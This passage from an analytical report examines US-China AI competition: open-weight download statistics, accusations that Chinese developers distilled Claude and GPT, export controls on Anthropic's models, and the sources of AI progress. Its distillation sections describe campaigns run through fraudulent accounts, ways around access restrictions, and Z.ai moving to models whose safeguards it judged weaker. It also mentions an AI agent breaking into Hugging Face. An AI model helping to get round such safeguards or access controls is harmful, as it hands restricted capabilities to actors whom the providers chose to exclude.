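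One part of the new rules, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says it is unsettled which activities count. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release within a week, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Beijing has not banned open release, but it now keeps a record of it and may soon be able to refuse it. Foreign access through websites and APIs would need no licence, so a company could avoid the new rules by keeping its weights at home and selling access, as American companies do.

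### Why the download figures differ

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, but analysts count different things. The table gives the main figures. The 56% and 35% are calculated from download counts in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), and the US share of derivatives is what remains after subtracting China's and Europe's shares.

| Source | What it counts | Period | China | US |
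|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all types of AI model created during the period | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads, with no stated method | Roughly the year to March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives (modified versions) of those models | February 2026 | 70% | 26% |
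| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Not given |

The first row comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Stanford HAI repeats the paper's 17.1% as China's share of all Hugging Face downloads, but that figure covers only models created within the year measured. Chinese developers had 6.3% of downloads and American developers 27.5% across the paper's full data, which start in 2020 and also exclude downloads of models more than a year old. The study includes image and speech models, and it counts each user at most once per model per day.

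A bigger reason for the low figure is that the study doesn't assign most downloads to a country. Individuals with no known affiliation account for 33.8% of downloads, and international or online groups for another 23.8%. Leaving these out raises China's share from 17.1% to 40% and the US share from 15.8% to 37%.

Hugging Face may have left them out too, which would explain its 41%. It says in the same report that models with no clear home country make up about half of all-time downloads. If that also held over the past year, 41% for China would leave only about 9% for the United States and every other country, which is hard to believe. Hugging Face could instead have credited modified models to the country of the original. A version of Qwen that a volunteer converted to run on a laptop might then count as Chinese, even though another method would list it as having no country.

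Lambert and Brand avoid the problem by tracking only well-known language models from identifiable companies. They found 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025. However, Lambert and Brand's figures include repeated downloads by automated systems, while Longpre and colleagues filtered many of these out.

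China's lead in downloads comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, or 82%. All the other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are well known for their models' capabilities despite having far fewer downloads than Qwen.

### Small models dominate

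Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads across all the language models that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Downloads are even more skewed toward small models across Hugging Face as a whole. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the company's mid-2026 data. Software downloaded one small model, which helps search engines compare sentences, 1.55 billion times in seven months. That is more than the combined downloads of all the Chinese language models in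 Lambert and Brand's data over more than two years.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use the largest models, because a program that tests software may download the same small model every day, whereas a company can download Kimi K3 once and serve a million customers with it. DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads, but these downloads are a small part of the total.

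### Use beyond downloads

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, gives the closest public measure of paid use. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures exclude Claude, Gemini and the closed GPT models. They also measure text rather than spending, so a nearly free model counts as much as an expensive one that processes the same amount of text. Use by companies that pay DeepSeek directly or run models on their own machines is not included. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but thought its customers were too unrepresentative.

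There is no comparable count of products built on Chinese models, only examples. Alibaba names HP and the drugmaker AstraZeneca as customers in its marketing, but this does not show how much they use Qwen. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the leading closed models refused to analyse the attack code, so the company used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Criminals also value being able to use models for work that closed ones refuse. Ding and Anderson relay a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

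Governments outside the United States and China often build national models from open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in these countries, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 language models that disclose how they were made, 23 build at least partly on existing open weights. Those weights can come from any country, so 23 is an upper limit on how many of the 40 use Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose the Chinese model Qwen3 for its main model.

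Research papers and patents give opposite impressions. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. In their papers, company researchers show only a modest preference for models from their own country. But a reference is weak evidence of use, because a researcher may mention Qwen only to compare another model with it.

Qwen and DeepSeek almost never appear in US patents, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid naming them in legal documents. Delay could explain part of the gap, since US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months. An application filed just after R1 came out in January 2025 would not normally have become public until July 2026.

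### Does wide use make Chinese models better?

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which the use of Chinese models helps developers improve them, and the improvements attract more users. Each step is plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for some of the supposed benefits than for others.

Outsiders do useful work on Chinese models. By mid-2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as of Meta's. The Qwen derivatives included 28,531 conversions to a format suited to ordinary computers. Alibaba made only 54 of these conversions, so volunteers have done much of its distribution for free.

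Jin and colleagues compared official open models with versions that outsiders had trained further, and found that the best of these derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard benchmarks. The advantage was largest for small models. But when thousands of people modify a model, a few versions will score well by luck or because somebody tuned them to the test. Alibaba benefits only if it learns what the outsiders changed and uses it in the next Qwen, and the comparison does not show that it does.

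Developers may learn from users in other ways. At least 72 local government bodies in China had integrated DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, and Chinese state media reported that they sent feedback to DeepSeek's engineers. This is the most direct documented benefit to a developer from releasing weights, although a company could get the same feedback from customers of a closed model. People who download weights may also report bugs. But DeepSeek can't see what customers do with its models on their own computers, whereas the developer of a closed model can see every request that reaches its service. This privacy is also what makes foreigners willing to use Chinese models.

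The evidence on whether open weights earn Chinese companies money is mixed. Li says that Z.ai earns some money from releasing them, but Stanford HAI considers it unproven that Chinese companies can turn popularity into profit. ChinaTalk says they have given up revenue for adoption. DeepSeek has to compete with every cloud company that offers DeepSeek's models, whereas Alibaba can earn money when people run any model on its cloud. Lawfare compares free weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries, which created demand for everything connected to it. Huawei already sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. If the comparison holds, the profits may go mostly to companies that own data centres.

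Openness also helps Chinese companies learn from one another, as when Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method for processing text more efficiently. The benefit to China as a whole is documented, but DeepSeek itself gains only if others publish something useful in turn. USCC says that several Chinese methods have become industry standards. Some Chinese scholars hope for broader influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt China's models to accept its technical standards and rules as well. So far this is a hope, and the benefits for recruitment are also still an assumption.

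Having the most users does not seem to put a Chinese developer ahead. If the feedback loop between use and improvement were strong, the most widely used models should have improved the fastest. Qwen has by far the most downloads and derivatives, yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have led the Chinese field since late 2025. This evidence is not decisive, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and the other developers can learn from Qwen's published weights.

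The timing also suggests that better models led to wider use, at least at first. Chinese open models overtook American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They took the lead in downloads about seven months later. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, since people choosing a free model tend to pick the best one. On this evidence, wide use is mostly a result of Chinese progress. It may also contribute to that progress, though probably more through Chinese developers sharing methods than through foreign users.

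### The American response

American companies and officials have started to treat open models as a matter of national competition. The US and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models, a shift for the United States, according to CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. The Department of Energy has an initiative to develop open models for science. In 2026, technology companies argued in an open letter that the world will judge American leadership by how widely an open ecosystem spreads, not by one frontier model. Nvidia published the letter as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and Microsoft (2026) published it too. Both companies would profit if open models spread, because Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them and Microsoft rents out computing power. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry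 real risks.

OpenAI has had the most success among the newer American entrants. Its models were downloaded 79 million times between July 2025 and March 2026, and most or all of those downloads were of its open GPT-OSS models. DeepSeek had 118 million downloads in the same period, and Qwen had 154 million in February 2026 alone. Nvidia, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, IBM and other newer or smaller American entrants had about 56 million between them from August 2025.

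Totals like these favour companies with many small models. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size and age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads *t* days after release / downloads of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age

OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model scored 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after two months. Among the largest models, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after one month, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. A good American open model can clearly attract users, but the two American models are in a size class with few strong competitors, which makes a high score easier to get.

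The United States trails China in the very largest open models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion, according to theCUBE Research. Most American open releases above 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a company that wants the most capable open model will usually choose a Chinese one.

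### Can wide use make up for a lag?

Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that open release has helped China catch up in adoption and global reach, even though its models trail the best American ones. It puts their capability at roughly 90% of an American model's, at a fraction of the cost. That trade-off is reasonable for many users. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, for example, may not mind using a model that is six months behind. Just Security also stresses adoption, arguing that the United States should worry less about restricting models and more about remaining the main platform on which others build.

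It is less clear that China can keep those users. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Meta's models had 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025, but by August none was in the top ten. theCUBE Research counters that models become hard to replace once companies build them into their software. Meta's record also supports this, since its models still made up about 10% of new derivatives long after they had left OpenRouter's top ten. A Chinese developer that stopped publishing good models would probably stop attracting new customers within months but keep some existing ones for years.

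Wide use has not solved the chip shortage either. In May 2026, when Chinese models were well ahead in downloads, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He had reason to stress his need for compute to investors, and evaluators have measured a far shorter lag. But he would have had less reason to complain if millions of downloads had brought DeepSeek the money and chips to train much larger models.

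## Do closed American models slow Chinese developers?

Closed models slow Chinese developers compared with open ones. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, any Chinese company with enough chips could run a copy the same day, and China's lag in released models would disappear until the next American release. But Chinese developers have apparently learned a great deal from the answers of closed models such as Claude and GPT. How much time an American company gains by keeping its weights private depends on how well it keeps rivals from learning this way and on how else they could reach the same capability.

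### What stays private and what gets out

Developers of closed models keep the weights private, and usually most of their data and methods too. They may also hide the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. These steps are valuable training data because they show how to solve a problem, whereas the answer may be a single number. Claude now gives users only a summary of the steps, which makes copied conversations less useful for training, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

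Some companies also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It also withholds one model, Mythos 5, from the general public in every country. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling publicly available models, but said it had seen no attempts on Mythos 5. Keeping a model almost entirely private therefore seems to protect it from distillation, but the developer gives up most of the revenue the model could earn.

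Withholding a model's weights doesn't stop other knowledge from spreading. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals learn what is possible from each launch. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, but anyone could see that a model trained to reason at length did much better at mathematics. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1's first version had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so a developer can work out how to build a capability once it knows the capability exists. R1 may not show this, though, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models.

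### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is easier with the teacher's weights than without them. A developer that has the weights can look up the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, and train the student to match them all. It does this by making the following number as small as possible, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token *w*, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary:

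−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

The customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the teacher chose, *w*\*, and has to train on that:

−log *q*(*w*\*)

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. If the teacher is 60% likely to write "so" and 40% likely to write "therefore", a developer who can see only its text gets just one of the two words from a single answer. Over many answers, the frequency of each word approaches the teacher's probabilities. Closed release thus makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

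A student model can also learn from grades the teacher model gives. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a student trained on a good judge's grades could in principle become better than the judge at the task. The Safety Report's claim that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier is therefore more likely to hold when the student imitates the teacher's answers than when it learns from the teacher's grades.

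Distillation helps most with post-training, which needs relatively few high-quality examples, as R1 showed. Pretraining takes far more text: DeepSeek reports using 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. US agencies accuse Z.ai of extracting "billions" of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, but ten billion would be less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining text. Distillation also requires a capable base model, which the developer still has to design and pretrain on its own chips.

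It is unclear how far distilled skills carry over to other tasks. Anthropic says its research found that general reasoning carries over widely, and that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if few of the copied conversations were about either. But Anthropic gives no scores, and Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests suggest that transfer is patchy. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. If so, distillation could give a Chinese developer much of an American model's ability without the restrictions on its use.

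### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI repeated the charge and said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. OpenAI later said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

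Anthropic has published the most figures. On 23 February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had held nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's September report covered more companies and gave higher counts. The Business Times puts the September total at nearly 200 million, while the figures for each company add up to about 190 million. Anthropic gives all the counts in the table as minimums.

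| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None given | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None given | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None given | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
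| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | |

The two reports cover different companies and periods, so the jump from 16 million to 190 million does not show that distillation grew twelvefold. The September figures are also hard to compare with one another. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's count covers only two weeks, and its daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Alibaba's total rose from 29 million to 151 million between two counts that overlap in May and June. Either Alibaba's use rose sharply in the summer or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to the company.

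The US government also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness doesn't mean the government directed the campaigns.

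CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. This claim is more believable as a description of post-training. It goes too far if it means all of their development, because distillation does not explain, for example, V3's efficient design.

### The denials, and what outsiders can check

China's government has responded more fully than the companies. On 9 September its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling "a large number" of Chinese models, though it named none. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Much of this response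 defends distillation as normal practice rather than denying that Chinese companies distilled American models.

Moonshot's denial is also narrow. In July it told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, and it denied that K3 owed its performance to distillation. That could be true even if Moonshot had used some of Claude's answers in post-training. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the six companies the US agencies named answered The Next Web's requests for comment, though Moonshot told the news agency AFP that it would not comment. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might stay silent on legal advice.

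Proving that distillation sped up a Chinese model would require showing that someone working for the Chinese developer collected an American model's answers, that the developer trained on them, and that the training improved its model. Anthropic probably has good evidence that the answers were collected and that the collectors worked for Chinese developers. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's activity to the company's public product plans. But outsiders cannot inspect its records. The government's advisory is some further evidence, although it may rest partly on what American companies told the agencies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times in September that the allegations were still contested.

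There is much less public evidence about how much the answers helped the Chinese developers. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of this, because many were not training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies, saving at least some of the replies for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba had about eight times as many exchanges a day as Z.ai, yet Z.ai has had the stronger models for much of the past year. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, but only the Chinese developers could do that with their own models.

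Anthropic has reasons to make distillation sound important, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that people wrongly take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on copying American models. That argument does fit other evidence. A person familiar with Z.ai, who had no obvious reason to help Anthropic's case, told Reuters that better defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5.

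The government claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 has little public support. Kratsios made the claim on 22 July, according to *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026). Anthropic's September report says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.ai. It says the requests that Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of models. Kratsios may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish, but for now his claim has less support than the broader claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

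### When Washington treated models as exports

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two closed models, much as it restricts chips. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. It cites a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, and the summary's title adds that the department authorised release to certain trusted partners.

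Сизов (2026) also reported the suspension in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that linked to a Bloomberg article of 1 July. Сизов wrote that the controls had been brief and that Anthropic had switched off access temporarily. Fable 5 was widely available again by the middle of July, when reviewers were comparing it with Kimi K3. Mythos 5 remained closed to the general public.

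The government's stated concern was apparently hacking, not distillation, but the episode shows what it would take to control models as exports. A chipmaker can check a buyer before shipping processors, but a company that runs a model online handles a constant stream of requests and would have to know each user's nationality. An American address or credit card would not be enough, because the rule covered foreigners in the United States. Unless companies can verify identity quickly and reliably, a rule aimed at foreigners will also cut off Americans.

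On the other hand, the government was able to cut off access to the models within days, which it could not have done with open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release. The licence rule probably changed little for Chinese developers, since Anthropic already refused to serve them, and those with fraudulent accounts lost access only because everybody did. The suspension also weakens Kratsios's claim about K3, because it left Moonshot little time to learn from Fable before releasing K3 on 16 July.

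Safeguards within a model can be more selective than restricting access to it. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's researchers then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Fable stayed available to other customers, but the American companies together had not stopped Z.ai from distilling hacking skills.

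Lee told The Korea Times that Washington had worked hard to control the inputs to AI, especially chips, and now seemed to be discovering that a model's outputs could be a form of technology transfer too. Outputs are harder to control because they are also what customers pay for. In the September advisory, the US agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

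### How much delay does withholding buy?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to think about this. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a good enough substitute elsewhere. They might develop one themselves, steal the weights, distil a model or wait for another company to release one. Each route has a rate, λ, which measures how likely it is to succeed per unit of time. If the routes are independent and their rates stay constant, the rates add up:

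λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … and expected wait = 1 / λ

Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese developer can try to match a new American model through distillation or its own research, and that each route succeeds at a rate of 0.6 a year. The combined rate is 1.2 a year, so the expected wait is 1 / 1.2 years, or ten months. If American companies stopped distillation completely, the rate would fall to 0.6 and the expected wait would double to 20 months. The effect would be much smaller for a developer with five such routes. For a combined rate of λ a year, the chance of success within a year is 1 − e^−λ.

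| Routes open | Combined rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |
| One | 0.6 | 20 months | 45% |
| Five | 3.0 | 4 months | 95% |
| Four | 2.4 | 5 months | 91% |

Closing one of two routes adds ten months, while closing one of five adds only one month. A defence against distillation could therefore delay a developer a lot or very little, depending on what else the developer can do. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. That difference is closer to the case with two routes. But following American work includes reading papers and studying products, so distillation accounts for only part of the difference.

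Commey's paper is about attackers and defenders in areas such as hacking, not national AI developers. Its main result is that withholding a model gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. For illustration, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, or waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the same reasoning applies to AI developers, closed American models may hold back a university or a small start-up more than Alibaba, which has the staff and money to pursue several routes to a substitute at once.

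Adding the rates is correct only if the routes are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, a chip shortage would slow both distillation and a developer's own research, and the wait would grow by more than the model predicts for the loss of one route. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out shocks that affect several routes at once.

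Developers can also put more effort into the routes that remain. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun to distil models from Google and Meta as Claude and GPT became harder to distil. In the example with two routes, if a developer that lost distillation worked harder on its own research and raised the rate for that route from 0.6 to 0.9, its expected wait would be about 13 months, not 20. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in April. One company's defences achieve little if Chinese developers can distil another company's model. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

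Constant rates are also a simplification, because they imply that a developer that has worked on a problem for a year is no closer to solving it than one that started yesterday. In the model, a substitute is either good enough or useless, whereas distillation tends to produce a partial copy. Commey's formulas are better for comparing defences than for predicting how many months any of them would add to China's lag.

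### Leaving the open market to China

The main argument against keeping American models closed is that people who want open models will use Chinese ones. According to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, many companies already prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, even though American ones are more capable. In July 2026, dozens of start-ups urged the Trump administration to be cautious about banning or strictly limiting foreign models. The suspension of Fable gave customers outside the United States another reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models in case they lose access to closed ones, and the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

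This is a good argument about influence and market share but a weaker one about the pace of Chinese AI, because wide use has not clearly made Chinese models improve faster. The shift to free models may affect American developers more, since they have less money for compute when they lose customers. That could shorten China's lag by slowing American developers, even if Chinese models improved no faster.

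Publishing the best American models would help Chinese developers far more than distillation does. They could get the full output probabilities instead of samples, see the architecture, and start their own training from the American weights, as many did with Llama. Commey notes that US support for open models can strengthen defenders at home but also give adversaries a substitute sooner.

American companies could instead release the weights of models slightly behind their best. If OpenAI released a model about as good as the leading Chinese open model, customers would have an American alternative, and Chinese developers would gain little capability they did not already have, though they might learn something from its design. OpenAI would lose some sales, because some customers would run the free model instead of paying for one of its cheaper closed models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models follow this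 approach, though they are much smaller than the largest Chinese releases.

Commey points out that a closed model brings in subscriptions and data about how people use it, whether or not secrecy delays anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably keep their best models closed even if doing so did not slow Chinese developers at all. Their decision to keep those models closed is therefore weak evidence that secrecy slows Chinese developers.

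## How much of AI progress comes from shared ideas?

More compute probably accounts for most of the progress in the best AI models up to early 2025, and shared ideas for a smaller part. Their contributions are hard to separate because the most valuable ideas of the past decade made large amounts of compute worth using.

A developer can improve its models by using more compute, adopting methods available to everyone, or finding methods its rivals lack. Researchers call the gains from generally available methods "shared algorithmic progress", and some call a company's private methods its "secret sauce".

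The effect of openness depends on how much private methods, chips and shared research each contribute to progress. If the leader is ahead because of private methods, publishing them would help followers catch up. Publishing would help much less if the lead comes from having more chips, and secrecy would then do little to protect that lead. If most progress comes from shared methods, restricting the exchange of research would slow everyone who depends on it.

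### Splitting up the scores of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made the most direct attempt to separate these sources. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting the scores for lucky guesses, they estimated this relationship:

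log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score *s* are ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). They account for points getting harder to gain near 100%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as big a step as going from 50% to 67%.

The compute term shows how much scores rise with training compute. The period effect shows how much better models did than earlier ones with the same compute and developer, which the study treats as shared progress. The developer effect compares a company's models with those of small developers with the same compute in the same period, and represents private methods. The model effect is whatever sets one model apart from others by the same company, such as fine-tuning or luck.

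A model that scores 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds to 0.79. The odds of a correct answer are then e^0.79, or about 2.2 to 1, which gives a score of 2.2 / 3.2, or 69%. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise the score to 83%.

Models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year with the same compute and developer. By the same coefficient (0.79), this period effect had the same effect on scores as 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute.

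Compute itself grew far more at the frontier. The top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The top model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The table breaks down this improvement, though the parts don't quite add up because of rounding.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
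| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's private methods | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. The multiplier is 7.5 for shared methods and 5,000 for compute. Comparing these directly understates shared methods' contribution, because each tenfold gain adds the same amount to the log-odds. By that measure, shared methods contributed about a quarter as much as compute.

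Methods matter more below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 17% in early 2023, and Nvidia's much smaller Minitron 4B later scored 18% with one fiftieth of the compute. Shared and private methods contributed about equally to this reduction. Developers also vary widely in how much they get out of their compute. Microsoft got as much out of its compute as a small developer would have got out of 60 times as much. By the same calculation, the figure is about 23 for the Chinese start-up 01.AI, 10 for OpenAI, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen and 2.3 for DeepSeek. The figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek are so uncertain that either developer may have had no advantage. There is no evidence here that American developers as a group had better private methods than Chinese ones.

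### How far to trust the split

The 7.5-fold gain is not an estimate of what publication contributed, because the period effect does not show how developers came to share a method. If five companies secretly discovered the same trick in the same year, the regression would count it as shared progress. It would also count a published method as private if nobody else adopted it.

It also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The table converts the study's published coefficients into compute.

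| Models included | Number | Gain from shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2-fold, not statistically significant |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 51-fold |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.7-fold, not statistically significant |

The 51-fold figure is partly an effect of converting score improvements into equivalent amounts of compute. Compute has a weaker measured effect on scores among the larger models, so matching a given improvement takes more of it. The full sample has a different problem. 770 of its models are versions of only 211 base models, and small developers modified many of them, so the sample's average reflects those developers more than OpenAI or DeepSeek.

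The study probably also overstates the training compute of some important models. It estimates compute as six times a model's parameters times its training tokens. Its figure for DeepSeek's V3, 10^25.8 operations, matches this formula with every parameter counted. But V3 uses only about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, so the true figure should be about 10^24.5.

This weakens the study's check on its main result. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 relies on an outsider's estimates of the model's size and training data, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which left V3 as the top model. They attribute 1.5 of V3's gain in log-odds over Llama 2 to compute. With the lower figure for V3's compute and the same coefficient, compute would contribute about 0.5 of an actual gain of 1.8, and better methods or distillation would explain most of the rest. The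 result for GPT-4.5 is more robust, because even if the model used only a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would still account for 2.1 of its gain of 2.5.

Distillation makes developers look more skilful than they are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A regression that counts only the student's compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so it overstates how much the developer's methods contributed. If Chinese companies distilled American models, some of their apparent skill comes from the compute American developers used to train those models.

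The data also stop in March 2025. They leave out reasoning models because the study had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. Adding the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues had excluded lowered the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. On a second test, of competition mathematics, shared methods had the same effect as using 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times on the first test, and compute's share of frontier performance was about 75%. Because much more work now goes into mathematics, programming and reasoning, compute's share may well be lower today than the headline figure.

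### Methods that only pay off at scale

The regression assumes that a better method helps large and small models in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this isn't true of some of the most important methods.

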